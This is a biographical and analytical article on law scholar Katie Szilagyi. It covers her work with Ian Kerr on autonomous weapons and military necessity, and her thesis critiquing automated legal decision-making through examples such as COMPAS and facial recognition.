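# Katie Szilagyi, law and technology scholar at the University of Manitoba

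## Training in engineering and law, and the Ottawa years with Ian Kerr, 2008 to 2021

Katie Szilagyi is a Canadian lawyer and legal scholar whose first degree was in engineering. The University of Manitoba lists her as an Associate Professor in its Faculty of Law, in Winnipeg. She writes about what happens to law when decisions pass from people to machines. Her main works are papers on autonomous weapons, written with the Ottawa law professor Ian Kerr, and a 2022 doctoral thesis and a 2026 book on artificial intelligence (AI) and the rule of law. The rule of law is the ideal that power is exercised under public, contestable rules that bind officials as well as citizens, though lawyers disagree about what else it requires.

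### What law and technology scholars study

Scholars of law and technology study how new devices affect existing legal rules and what rules a society should make for those devices. The field has no natural boundary. The University of Ottawa's *Call for applications for the 2017 « Technoships »*, an advertisement for student research posts, listed eighteen topics, including trademarks, telecoms, whistleblowers, robotics and traditional knowledge.

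Much of the daily work of law is reasoning by analogy. Szilagyi (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence & the Machine-ation of the Rule of Law*, gives an example from contract law. Under the old postal rule, a contract was formed when the person accepting an offer mailed the letter, even though the other side had not yet seen it. When businesses began using telex, a network of machines that typed out messages at a distance, English judges had to decide whether a telex was more like a letter or a conversation. They chose conversation, because somebody had to switch on the receiving machine and be there to take the message. Acceptance by telex therefore counts from the moment it arrives.

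Technological neutrality is the assumption that a technology, or a law about it, favours no particular values or outcomes. The usual illustration is a hammer, which its holder can use to build a house or break a head. An engineering student made this comparison when Szilagyi presented early doctoral research. She had been describing Twitter's tool for cropping photographs, which kept the light-skinned person and cut out the dark-skinned one when a picture showed both. The tool's defenders said that it only looked for contrast, so the result was mathematics and not racism. Szilagyi answers in her thesis that the hammer comparison is true on its face but leaves out the law, because society long ago worked out what people may do with hammers and nobody had yet done the same for the cropping tool.

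That answer treats the hammer itself as neutral and relies entirely on the rules around it, which is a large concession. She takes a stronger argument from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Some apartment buildings in Berlin had a front-door key that residents could not pull out after unlocking the door. To get it back, they had to push it through to the other side and lock the door behind them. The key does the job of a sign asking people to lock up, and does it better. Its design favours that outcome whatever the resident wants. One probably has to decide case by case whether a technology resembles the key or the hammer.

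Lawyers also use the phrase for writing and reading statutes so that they still apply when technology changes. In a 2012 case about music in video games, the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether a download was a "communication to the public", for which composers could collect a royalty. The court saw no practical difference between downloading a game and buying a copy in a shop, and called the Internet "a technological taxi" that delivers the same work. This idea is more modest than the one about hammers, because a reader can accept it as a fair rule for royalties and still think that the Internet has changed who makes games, who sells them and who gets paid.

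### From biosystems engineering to Kerr's research team

Szilagyi earned a Bachelor of Science in biosystems engineering, which deals with farms, food and other living systems, at the University of Manitoba in 2008. She also worked in life sciences governance for Manitoba's public service, most likely before she arrived at the University of Ottawa's law school in 2009. Kerr's *Research Team*, a web page about his students, introduces her as a "former engineer, erstwhile public servant" who then went to law school. The University of Ottawa's *Katie Szilagyi appointed Assistant Professor of Law at the University of Manitoba* mentions the government job after her years in legal practice, which suggests a later date, but doesn't say when she held it.

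In her first year there she won a "Technoship" with Kerr, a small research post that the university reserved for first-year law students to give them some pay and an early mentor. By 2017 there were around twenty places, each with a $1,000 bursary for about sixty hours' work over twelve weeks. Szilagyi dates their connection to a conversation at law school orientation, and in her thesis she says she cannot imagine how her life would have gone without it.

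Kerr had joined the Ottawa faculty in 2000 and had appointments in law, medicine, philosophy and information studies. From 2001 he held the federally funded Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology. The University of Ottawa credits him with choosing that title before most people saw the ethics of technology as a subject. The *Press Kit* on his website divides his research into two themes: privacy and surveillance, and "human-machine mergers". In practice the chair covered many subjects, including electronic contracts, digital locks on copyrighted works, technologies for enhancing the human body, and robots. He led On the Identity Trail, a multi-million-dollar project on anonymity and privacy online. He also addressed member states at the United Nations in favour of a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human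 input.

In *In Memoriam*, Kerr's colleague Geist (2019) credits him with making Ottawa a leader in technology law. Geist recalls telling Kerr, while trying to recruit him, that Ottawa would lead the field whatever Kerr decided, and says he was wrong. Geist was a friend writing the day after Kerr's death, so some generosity is to be expected, but the dates fit his account. When the university celebrated 25 years of technology law in 2025, it was counting from about the time Kerr arrived.

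Students on his team researched whatever he was working on, including brain scans as lie detectors, radio tags, encryption, the licence terms attached to implanted medical devices, driverless cars and golems. Some helped him build his first course on robot law and then enrolled in it. Others wrote papers or travelled to conferences with him. In her entry on Kerr's page, Szilagyi describes panicking early on that everyone else at law school had read Kafka, then reading "everything under the sun" for him, which she calls the best liberal arts education one could ask for.

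Kerr says on the same page that he hopes it will attract recruits, and a student who had a bad time is unlikely to have written an entry for it, so his students' careers are better evidence. Kristen Thomasen, whom Szilagyi thanks in her thesis for her friendship, began as a first-year researcher on privacy and social media. According to *Kristen Thomasen*, a page on Kerr's website, she clerked at the Supreme Court of Canada, returned to write a doctorate with Kerr on drones and privacy, and became a professor of law, robotics and society at the University of Windsor. Szilagyi followed much the same path. She also became one of Kerr's regular co-authors, and he called her one of his favourites in *Asleep at the switch*, where he posted their chapter on killer robots (Kerr and Szilagyi, 2019).

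The Centre for Law, Technology and Society housed this work. The University of Ottawa dates the centre's founding to 2009, the year Szilagyi arrived. It formally opened on 5 March 2010 with a talk on pervasive tracking and free speech, according to the University of Maine's *Onsrud Speaks at Law and Technology Centers* (2010). The University of Ottawa's *Shaping Technology for Society Conference* reports that by October 2025 the centre had 27 faculty members and more than 150 fellows, researchers and students.

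Szilagyi and some fellow students also had a smaller robotics reading group called SuperSixPack Robotnik. Another of Kerr's researchers remembers a field trip to California with Kerr and "the super six pack", presumably the same people. In her thesis, Szilagyi names the group, the We Robot conference and her later master's studies in Tel Aviv as places where her ideas first took hold. She says Ryan Calo, an American law professor and one of the creators of We Robot, pointed her to James Boyd White's *Heracles' Bow*, which became central to her understanding of law as narrative, the school of thought that treats law as a story a community keeps writing and contesting. A workshop in Tel Aviv introduced her to Robert Cover, the other main writer she draws on for that view. Kerr and his students introduced her to the subjects of robots, privacy and autonomous weapons, but a good part of her theory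 of law seems to have come from elsewhere.

### Court, practice and Tel Aviv

Szilagyi finished her law degree, a Juris Doctor (JD), in 2012, with joint specialisations in law and technology and in international law, both of which bear on autonomous weapons. That year she also competed on the first team Ottawa sent to the Oxford International IP Moot, where students argue a fictional intellectual property case before judges.

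She then clerked for about a year for two judges of the Federal Court of Appeal, Marc Nadon and Wyman W. Webb, a job that involves legal research and helping judges prepare their cases. Next she practised commercial litigation at a large Toronto firm, for "several years" according to the university's appointment notice. The University of Ottawa's *Katie Szilagyi*, a profile from her time as a doctoral student, says she did this for a couple of years and spent a couple more travelling the world alone. The shorter figure fits the dates better, because she had also completed a master's degree (LLM) in law and technology at Tel Aviv University by 2017, and all of this happened within five years.

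Szilagyi's short time in practice seems to have influenced a passage of her thesis on electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over its relevant documents. Software sorts the files by keyword, and the supervising lawyer spot-checks the result. Szilagyi accepts that this satisfies a lawyer's professional duty, but she worries about the one damning document that contains none of the keywords.

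### The doctorate, before and after Kerr's death

She returned to Ottawa in 2017 to write a doctorate under Kerr, with a Joseph-Armand Bombardier scholarship from Canada's federal research council for the social sciences and humanities. She also taught part-time, covering first-year Contracts, which Kerr taught as well, and two upper-year seminars she designed, Privacy Law and "Law, Technology, and the Future". She says the seminar students were "unsuspecting guinea pigs" for many of the ideas in her thesis. With Jeremy de Beer, an Ottawa law professor, she coached the university's three intellectual property moot teams, including the one for the Oxford contest, where she had competed.

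In the summer of 2019 she went to Brazil as one of eleven fellows of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, a research organisation whose team had helped create Brazil's 2014 law on Internet rights. The University of Ottawa announced that her subject was the influence of technology on political and legislative processes in an age of big data. ITS Rio's *ITS Global Policy Fellowship 2019* sets out a four-week programme, from 24 June to 19 July: an introduction to the institute's projects, a summer school at which each fellow gave a lecture, visits to technology companies in São Paulo, and a last week of meetings in Rio. The fellowship was closer to policy work than most of what she had done at Ottawa.

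Kerr died less than six weeks after the programme ended. The University of Ottawa gives the date as 27 August 2019 and the cause as complications from cancer. He was 54, according to Slaw's *A Life Well-Lived in Legal Education and Beyond* (2019).

It is not entirely clear who supervised the thesis after that. The University of Ottawa profile from Szilagyi's doctoral years names Jane Bailey, a law professor at the Centre, as supervisor, but the university's notice of her successful defence in 2022 names "the late Professor Ian Kerr" and lists Bailey among the examiners. Szilagyi thanks an advisory committee of Bailey, Peter Oliver and Jason Millar, and says that Oliver gave extensive written comments. Probably Bailey took over the formal role, the three of them shared the reading, and the university kept Kerr's name on the work because he had begun supervising it. Szilagyi writes that she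 missed having Kerr look over the pages, though not nearly as much as she missed his friendship.

Millar had worked as an engineer before taking a doctorate in philosophy, and he too had been on Kerr's research team. At Ottawa he runs the Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab (CRAiEDL). The lab develops concepts and tools that students, companies and policymakers can use when they design or deploy robots and AI, according to the University of Ottawa's *Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab*. Szilagyi joined the lab during her doctorate and worked there with both engineering and law students. Millar was also one of the three readers of her thesis on law and machine learning.

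In 2020 she and Millar chaired We Robot with Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor who had directed the Centre. Kerr was one of the conference's three founders. It began at the University of Miami in 2012 and draws lawyers, engineers, philosophers and officials to discuss robots and AI. Unusually, a discussant presents the author's unfinished paper and suggests improvements before the author replies. Earlier editions had all taken place at American universities, and Dunn notes that Ottawa's was to be the first at a Canadian faculty.

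The organisers had planned for about 200 people on 2–4 April 2020, but the pandemic stopped that. Over the summer they recorded the paper sessions by video instead, and released them online between 22 and 25 September, with free registration and public comments on YouTube and Twitter. The University of Ottawa's published programme overlaps considerably with Szilagyi's thesis. It included a session on facial recognition, to which she gives a chapter, and a paper by Teresa Scassa on the Canadian government's directive on automated decision-making. Scassa later commented on drafts of the thesis. The organisers also gave a prize in Kerr's memory for the best paper by an emerging scholar. In 2025, Szilagyi and Marina Pavlović of Ottawa shared another award in his name for their paper on contracts and generative AI.

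She left for a tenure-track post at the University of Manitoba on 1 July 2021, with the thesis still to finish.

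## The papers with Ian Kerr on autonomous weapons and the laws of war

By the time she left Ottawa, Szilagyi had published two papers with Kerr on lethal autonomous weapons. Their main claim is that once an army has a weapon that can do something new, attacks nobody used to consider begin to look necessary. This matters because necessity is both a military and a legal test in war.

The test belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought. Kerr and Szilagyi rely on three of its principles. Distinction, which they call discrimination, forbids soldiers to aim attacks at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the harm it will probably do to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Military necessity forbids any force beyond what a legitimate military aim requires. Armies also invoke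 necessity to justify destruction that the law allows, but it can't override the other two principles. An officer who shells a crowded market to break the enemy's morale can't defend the attack by saying it would shorten the war.

### "Asleep at the Switch?"

This chapter came out in 2016 in *Robot Law*, a collection Kerr edited with Ryan Calo and Michael Froomkin. Kristen Thomasen, who had also started as one of Kerr's student researchers, wrote the preceding chapter, on robot-enhanced interrogation.

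Kerr and Szilagyi start with the state of robotic warfare and the advantages that armies hope to get from it. Kerr (2014) lists the usual ones in *Keep Killer Robots Fictional*, a newspaper article he wrote alone: robots don't get tired, lose their tempers or want revenge for a dead comrade. Supporters add that engineers can program robots to follow the rules of war more reliably than people do.

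From there it is easy to conclude that such weapons are inevitable. Heller (2023) takes this view in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that states are racing to build them because they are expected to bring precision, speed and fewer dead soldiers, and because no government wants to be the one without them. The United States spent $18 billion on research into unmanned systems between 2016 and 2020, and Russia said it wanted AI to run a third of its military by 2030.

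Kerr and Szilagyi answer that the weapons are "evitable", an old word for avoidable. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had used the word, which he took from an Isaac Asimov short story, in the title of a 2012 article calling for a ban. Governments choose what to fund, buy and deploy, so they can also choose not to. Kerr's newspaper article asked Canada to begin with a national moratorium and to be open about how it reviews new weapons. This shows that adoption is a choice, which is all the chapter's argument requires. It is much less clear that any one country can make the choice alone, since a Canadian moratorium would not reassure a government worried about Russia.

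Kerr and Szilagyi also reject technological neutrality, the idea behind the hammer comparison, which has a long history in arguments about weapons. When the military lawyer Schmitt (2013) replied to a Human Rights Watch report against killer robots, he opened with a line from Seneca that calls a sword "a tool in the killer's hands". If that is right, the law can concentrate on what people do with the sword. Kerr and Szilagyi think this is unsafe, because a new weapon changes the choices available to the person holding it.

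Kerr and Szilagyi's central claim is that when a technology makes something possible for the first time, people start to include it among the things they might need to do. Soldiers call equipment a "force multiplier" if it lets the same number of troops achieve more. Kerr and Szilagyi apply the phrase to a legal principle, arguing that autonomous weapons multiply military necessity.

Suppose a missile crew keeps its launcher in a tunnel under a town. Once a night, at an unpredictable time, the crew drives out, fires and is back underground within ninety seconds. Its side jams radio signals over the town, so the enemy can't steer a drone there remotely, and no aircraft can arrive in time. The only way to hit the launcher is to flatten the streets around it, which would kill hundreds of people and be plainly disproportionate. So the army under attack shoots down the missiles it can and puts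 up with the rest. Then it buys a drone that can circle for hours without a radio link, recognise the launcher and attack by itself. Two people who live near the tunnel will probably die. The commander can now truthfully say that the launcher is a military target, that only this strike will stop the missiles, and that two deaths are not excessive. The rules are the same, but because the army now has the drone, a strike that nobody was considering a year ago has become a military necessity.

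### "Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies?"

The journal *Law, Culture and the Humanities* printed the second paper in February 2018. Kerr and Szilagyi (2018), in *Evitable Conflicts, Inevitable Technologies*, examine what the subtitle calls "The Science and Fiction of Robotic Warfare and IHL". (SSRN, a website where scholars post their papers, lists it as an article on "Robotic Welfare", which is a mistake.)

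The journal paper was printed second but may well be the older of the two. It belongs to a symposium on international law and science fiction, and *International Law and Science Fiction* (2013), a notice on a law and literature blog, announced the symposium's introduction for the journal's 2013 volume. Kerr's newspaper article of April 2014 also ends its argument in almost the same words as the paper's abstract. The journal probably put the paper online years before printing it. The chapter may also have appeared before the book did, since Sousa e Silva (2016), in a review also titled *Robot Law*, noted that some of the book's contents had already appeared in other forms.

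In *The Human Conditioning*, their introduction to the symposium, Ben-Naftali and Triger (2018) complain that international lawyers have paid too little attention to new technologies, partly because they see these technologies as science fiction. They suggest that lawyers look at how science fiction has portrayed people and machines. Their two examples are cloning and organ donation, which create or save life, and lethal autonomous robots, which end it.

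In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", huge computers run the world's economy so well that war has become avoidable, and the story ends with the thought that only the machines are now inevitable. Kerr and Szilagyi's title takes up this pairing of evitable conflict and inevitable machines and adds a question mark. In his newspaper article, Kerr explained that Asimov imagined robots with obedience built in, which would let people stop fearing them and begin to trust them. Engineers who try to build a robot that obeys IHL offer much the same reassurance. Kerr was less worried about a robot uprising than about people willingly handing over control and then finding that they depended on the machines.

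Kerr and Szilagyi draw on science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other, for the idea that a technology has an ideology embedded in it. The Berlin door key that Szilagyi later borrowed from Latour for her thesis is a small domestic example. In war, they say, a new weapon exerts a "normative pull". People come to treat what it can do as what the situation requires, and battlefield practices change to fit.

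The paper therefore adds to the chapter's argument by putting some of the blame on IHL. The law is supposed to be neutral about technology, with the same tests applying to a spear and a drone. Kerr and Szilagyi argue that this lets technology influence the results, because what an aim requires depends on what the army can do. Even robots that followed IHL perfectly would increase the destruction it permits.

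The claim that technology exerts a normative pull is about how people behave, so evidence could in principle confirm or refute it, and American drone strikes are a reasonable place to look. According to Heller, the vast majority of drone killings have been "signature strikes", attacks on groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism. It is hard to imagine a government sending commandos into a foreign country, at great risk, to kill men it could not identify. Drones removed much of that risk, and such killings became routine. But the United States was also fighting a new kind of war in those years, with a much broader idea of who the enemy was, so it is difficult to say how much of the change came from the drones.

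### Does necessity really expand?

The principle of distinction holds up fairly well against the argument. The people living near the tunnel are still civilians after the army buys its drone, and nobody may aim at them. But someone has to set the criteria the machine uses to identify fighters. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, reports that some current targeting systems treat regularly changing one's phone number, together with other signs, as evidence that a person is a combatant. Many civilians in a war zone change their phone numbers too. An army that wants more targets can loosen the criteria without deciding to attack civilians.

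Kerr and Szilagyi also say that expanding necessity skews proportionality, presumably because a strike that seems necessary also seems to offer a large military advantage, and a large advantage justifies more civilian deaths. But the treaty rule requires weighing expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct" advantage of the particular attack. In the example, destroying the launcher would have been just as useful before the drone arrived. The drone changed the expected deaths, cutting them from hundreds to two.

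Heller sees this as a major point in favour of autonomous weapons, because greater accuracy means less harm to civilians and so fewer problems with proportionality. He takes an example from *Slaughterbots*, a short campaign film in which a drone smaller than a man's hand kills by firing three grams of explosive into the target's forehead. If armies used such drones only against military targets, he writes, the attacks would always be proportionate, because the expected harm to civilians would be zero.

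This example seems to support Kerr and Szilagyi almost as much as it supports Heller. If every strike passes the proportionality test, the test no longer limits the number of strikes. Suppose the enemy has forty launchers in forty towns. Forty drone strikes would lawfully kill about eighty civilians, where the army used to kill none because it had no lawful way to attack. That may still be worthwhile if the missiles were killing thousands. But the test applies to each attack separately, not to the total of eighty deaths. So Kerr and Szilagyi seem to be right that the total amount of permitted force can grow, but their claim that the proportionality calculation itself becomes skewed seems weaker.

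Necessity may have been a weak limit even before autonomous weapons. On Heller's reading of IHL, an army may attack an enemy in uniform at any time and place, with any amount of force. If so, a soldier asleep far behind the lines used to be protected mostly because the enemy couldn't reach him. Autonomous weapons would let armies use much more of this legal permission without widening it, since it was already about as wide as it could be. Kerr and Szilagyi's wording is consistent with this view, since they usually write about what people *perceive* as necessary.

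*The Problem with Killer Robots* argues that new capabilities should make necessity narrower. It accepts everything that supporters say about autonomous weapons and concludes that lethal ones would be illegal. Soldiers often have to kill to avoid being killed. A robot has no life to protect, and if it is also as fast and precise as its supporters believe, it can presumably wait, or shoot out a launcher's tyres. Killing its crew would then be unnecessary harm, which the principle of necessity forbids. Lawyers who share Heller's view that any amount of force is lawful against a uniformed enemy will not accept this argument. But it does show that a capability's effect on necessity depends on what an army builds it to do, since armies that ask only for machines that kill will find killing necessary.

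Another difficulty is that very little of this is specific to autonomous weapons. Bombers and long-range missiles also put new targets within reach, and presumably made it seem necessary to hit them. Kerr and Szilagyi might reply that autonomous weapons go further because they remove the shortage of pilots and operators as well as the limits of distance. That is plausible, but it makes their objection to autonomous weapons a matter of degree.

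Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize and helped start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, makes a similar-sounding claim in Vice's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*. She says that if these weapons reach the battlefield, they will create "military necessity where none yet exists". Williams mostly means the need to own them, because once one army has them, its rivals must have them too, and an arms race begins. Kerr and Szilagyi are mainly concerned with what an army feels obliged to do with the weapons once it has them.

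### Heller's defence of the machines, and two replies

Heller's main argument is against the many critics who object to autonomous weapons because they aren't human. In his view, these critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, stays calm and reliably does what he has decided to do. He takes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch thinks a human soldier would understand her fear and hold his fire. Heller asks the reader to imagine that the children are fifteen-year-old boys and the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours and recently watched a friend die. He thinks this soldier is very likely to make a mistake. He concedes that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing helpful, a person is better equipped than a machine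 to recognise a game.

Heller also argues that applying much of IHL requires less understanding than people suppose. The law protects a soldier who visibly surrenders, by raising his hands or waving a white flag, whatever he is thinking. Heller argues that a camera and software can recognise those gestures, and he cites the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood, who says existing weapons can already recognise raised hands. He believes the law will require states to use machines if they come to spare more civilians than human soldiers do.

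Most of this does not affect Kerr and Szilagyi's central claim, because they are willing to assume that the robots obey the law. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) likewise argue against the weapons while assuming that the weapons might follow the rules better than people. Kerr also argued in 2014 that robots were nowhere near able to apply the three principles. Improvements in the technology weaken that objection but strengthen the argument about necessity, since a more capable weapon makes more attacks possible.

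Kerr and Heller agree that a country that can fight without losing its own soldiers will go to war more easily. Heller calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. He thinks critics have understated it, because voters will also mind a war less if few foreign civilians die. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, part of a symposium on Heller's article, Schwarz and Renic (2025) accuse him of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. Some of his evidence is thin. To show that machines can tell real guns from toys, he cites a detector with nearly 95% certainty, but Schwarz and Renic traced the figure to a company's promotional video for a product that looks for hidden weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. This is a good criticism of the evidence Heller had in 2023, but it gives little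 reason to expect that machines will stay bad at recognising things. Heller will probably turn out to be right, at least about recognising uniforms and vehicles.

Bo's reply in the same symposium is harder to rebut. Armies don't publish statistics on how often their soldiers hit the wrong target, so nobody has a human error rate to compare with the machine's. Most states also plan to use people and AI together, which makes it difficult to tell whether a person or the AI caused a mistaken strike.

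### Weapons in use and talks at the United Nations

Armies already have weapons that can attack without further human input. Heller says fighters have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. He also lists Russia's Lancet drone and Ukraine's Punisher, but says it is unclear whether anyone has let those two attack unsupervised. Systems that only suggest targets have also greatly increased the pace of war. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using the American Project Maven could approve as many as eighty targets in an hour. Bo cites one in which an officer spent about twenty seconds on each person marked by Israel's Lavender system, mainly to check that the target was male. Diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons soon after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in 2013. In October 2022 seventy states, including the United States and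 Britain, acknowledged in a joint statement at the UN General Assembly that they disagreed about what "meaningful human control" requires. In 2025 Bo found that states still had no shared view of how accurate an autonomous weapon must be. A treaty that required a human to approve every strike would rule out the drone over the tunnel, but if that person had only twenty seconds to decide, it would do little about the growth in targets that Kerr and Szilagyi predicted.

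## The argument about AI and the rule of law, from the 2022 thesis to the 2026 book

Kerr and Szilagyi had argued that a new machine can change what a legal test permits without anyone amending the law. In her doctoral work, Szilagyi turned from warfare to the courts and asked what would happen to law if machines took over judging.

Her main opponent is Benjamin Alarie, a Toronto law professor and co-founder of the legal software company Blue J Legal. In 2016 he predicted a "legal singularity", the point at which legal knowledge forms a complete data set and legal uncertainty disappears. People might still dispute the facts, but once those were settled, the legal consequences would follow immediately. Alarie expected tax law to reach this point first. Large systems of rules that anyone can query would replace vague standards, then governments would use better tools to distribute benefits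 and burdens, and eventually the law would need little further change.

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, another Blue J founder, proposed a related idea, "microdirectives", which are instructions that software would tailor to each person's circumstances. A driver might get a personal speed limit for a particular road on a rainy night, instead of reading the limit on a sign. Szilagyi calls these writers legal futurists.

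She criticised them in a lecture on 23 January 2019, in a series for young researchers run by the LexUM Chair. In *Self-Driving Laws*, Szilagyi (2019) objected that they assumed machines could outperform people without asking what good performance in law would be. She was then mostly concerned with administrative decisions, such as those of government officials and tribunals. By 2022 she had widened the argument to courts and private companies.

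Szilagyi uses "self-driving laws" in two ways. In the thesis abstract, the term means regulating society entirely by machine, but in the introduction it means the parts of the legal process that automated systems run, such as ticketing by red-light cameras. An argument against automating the whole legal system doesn't necessarily apply to ticketing by camera.

### From Dworkin's chain novel to Cover's stories

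The thesis builds on the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared judges to people writing a novel in turns. Each author receives the chapters so far and has to add one that fits. Similarly, a judge has to reach a decision that fits past decisions and the principles that justify them.

This matters most in a hard case, a legal dispute that no settled rule decides. One of Dworkin's examples is *McLoughlin*, an English case about a mother who suffered shock after seeing her injured family in hospital. Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and knows every earlier decision, considering six principles that might settle the case. One would compensate people only for physical injuries. Another would compensate them for any injury the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, and a third would do the same unless paying would ruin the defendant financially.

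Szilagyi accepts much of this picture, which is already a problem for the futurists, since a program can't look up an answer that nobody has written down. But she rejects Dworkin's belief that Hercules would reach one right answer. Hercules, a judge with unlimited time and a perfect memory, sounds a lot like a computer, and Daniel Goldsworthy, another futurist, has suggested that machine learning could realize Dworkin's ideal.

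She also objects that Hercules looks only to past cases. Canadian courts long ignored the legal traditions of Indigenous peoples, who pass many of them on through stories and ceremonies rather than statutes. Even a clever judge who faithfully extends those courts' decisions will go on ignoring these traditions.

Szilagyi's objections are stronger against the people who borrowed Hercules than against Dworkin himself. Dworkin allowed Hercules to discard old decisions as mistakes when they clashed with the principles behind the rest. He also wrote that "no electronic magician" could turn his arguments into a program whose verdicts everyone would accept, a passage Szilagyi quotes.

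She turns to Robert Cover's 1983 essay "Nomos and Narrative" to supply what Hercules lacks. Cover argued that rules get their meaning from the stories a community tells about them. Eating a snack is usually trivial, but for an observant Jew on the fast day of Yom Kippur it is a desecration. Keeping money in the bank is ordinary unless the owner is refusing to pay taxes with it. Cover also thought that law exists in the tension between the world as it is and the world people think they could have, and that the two have to be close enough for people to work towards the better one.

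Lucie White, a legal aid lawyer who became a scholar, gives an example of a story that didn't fit the official categories. Her client, Mrs G, faced a hearing about an overpayment of welfare benefits, and it mattered whether new shoes for her daughters counted as "life necessities". Mrs G had agreed with White to use that phrase, but at the hearing she said instead that she had bought "Sunday shoes". A database might record the shoes and the price, but probably not what she was telling the officials about her family and its dignity.

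Szilagyi concludes that a system trained on the past can't imagine a different future, which is part of law's work. Lawyers argue to judges about what the law could become as well as what it is, sometimes by reviving a dissent that hardly anyone noticed at the time. If a machine always gives the answer that best fits past decisions, such dissents lose their purpose, and in effect one system decides how the law develops.

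### Three questions about COMPAS

Szilagyi tests particular technologies by asking which process, which values and whose story dominate. She examines the process a tool uses to reach its results, looking for easy answers to hard cases. She looks for disputed values, such as fairness, that the designers have settled without saying so. She also asks whose story, or account of the world, the tool treats as true.

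Her fullest example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The American company Northpointe developed it in 1998 to estimate, from 137 pieces of information, the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis after he drove a car that someone had used in a shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The presentence report warned the court not to use the scores to decide his sentence. The judge still cited them, along with his record and the seriousness of the crime, and sent him to prison for six years.

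Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula, and that it was wrong to take his sex into account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It said that he had been able to check the 21 answers he had given, that the rest was mostly historical fact, and that men reoffend more often than women. But it required future reports to carry warnings and barred judges from treating a score as decisive.

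Szilagyi doubts that warnings help much, because people tend to trust a computer's answer and find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. She also cites an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who gave untrained people recruited online seven facts about each defendant and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The participants were right 62.8% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS, and pooling their answers raised the figure to 67%. A formula with only two inputs, age and previous convictions, also did about as well as COMPAS.

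These results count against COMPAS, but they also weaken part of Szilagyi's case against automation. If two facts predict as well as 137, a court could use a formula short enough to print on a card, and a defendant like Loomis could check and dispute every step. The secrecy comes from Northpointe's business model, so a legislature could forbid it.

**Which values dominate?** In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared more than 7,000 COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants went on to reoffend. COMPAS had given a higher-risk label to 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, and to 23.5% of white defendants who did not. (Szilagyi mistakenly presents these numbers as each race's share of the wrongly labelled people.) The opposite error was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had labelled 47.7% of white reoffenders as low-risk, against 28% of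 Black reoffenders. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same chance of arrest whatever the defendant's race.

Both were right, as an invented example shows. A tool labels each person in two groups of 100 as high-risk or low-risk. In each group, police later arrest three quarters of the people labeled high-risk and a fifth of those labeled low-risk, so the labels mean the same thing in both. But the tool labels 60 people high-risk in the first group and only 20 in the second, because arrests are more common in the first.

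| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 60 | 20 |
| Later arrested | 53 | 31 |
| Not arrested | 47 | 69 |
| Not arrested, but labelled high-risk | 15 (32%) | 5 (7%) |
| Arrested, but labelled low-risk | 8 (15%) | 16 (52%) |

Someone in the first group who stays out of trouble is more than four times as likely to have been given the damaging label. When the groups' arrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can give its labels the same meaning for each group and also equalise both kinds of error rate. Somebody has to choose which of these to equalise, and in this case Northpointe made that choice for the courts.

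The arrest rates are a poor measure of crime. Szilagyi quotes the law professor Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who says that three past arrests told her almost nothing about a Black man there, because the police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. She considered three arrests a bad sign in a white man. Race is not among the 137 inputs, but arrest records and other facts partly stand in for it.

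**Whose story dominates?** Szilagyi borrows an example from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman. Parents find a bat in the room with their baby. It probably didn't bite her and probably doesn't have rabies, but the doctor treats her anyway, because a mistake would kill her. The parents should act as if the bat were rabid without believing that it is. Szilagyi fears that courts will lose this distinction. A judge may detain someone as a precaution based on a score, and the next official to read the file then believes the person is dangerous.

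Her alternative is to make more room for the defendant's own history. Since 1996 Canada's Criminal Code has required judges to consider every reasonable alternative to prison, with particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders. In *R v Gladue* the Supreme Court of Canada explained that these circumstances include the background factors that bring so many Indigenous people before the courts. Szilagyi thinks it would be hard, if not impossible, to capture such a history in 137 variables. She admits that the reform has not ended discrimination and that people from marginalised communities often hear terrible things in court. Her example is a good reason not to replace the hearing with a score, but a weaker reason to exclude the score altogether, since a judge could consider both.

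### Facial recognition and GPT-3

Szilagyi asks the same three questions about facial recognition, with Clearview AI as her main example. The company built a search engine for faces from photographs it had copied from the Internet. The disputed value in this chapter is privacy, and she compares three theories of it: that privacy is a matter of managing consent, that information should stay within the setting where a person shared it, and that whoever holds the information owes that person loyalty.

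She thinks individual consent is a naive basis for privacy, because companies combine people's data to learn about whole populations. One person's agreement therefore affects others who never agreed. She also relies on *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems did worst on the faces of darker-skinned women. Engineers can reduce those errors with better training data, but a system that recognises everyone perfectly makes the privacy problem worse.

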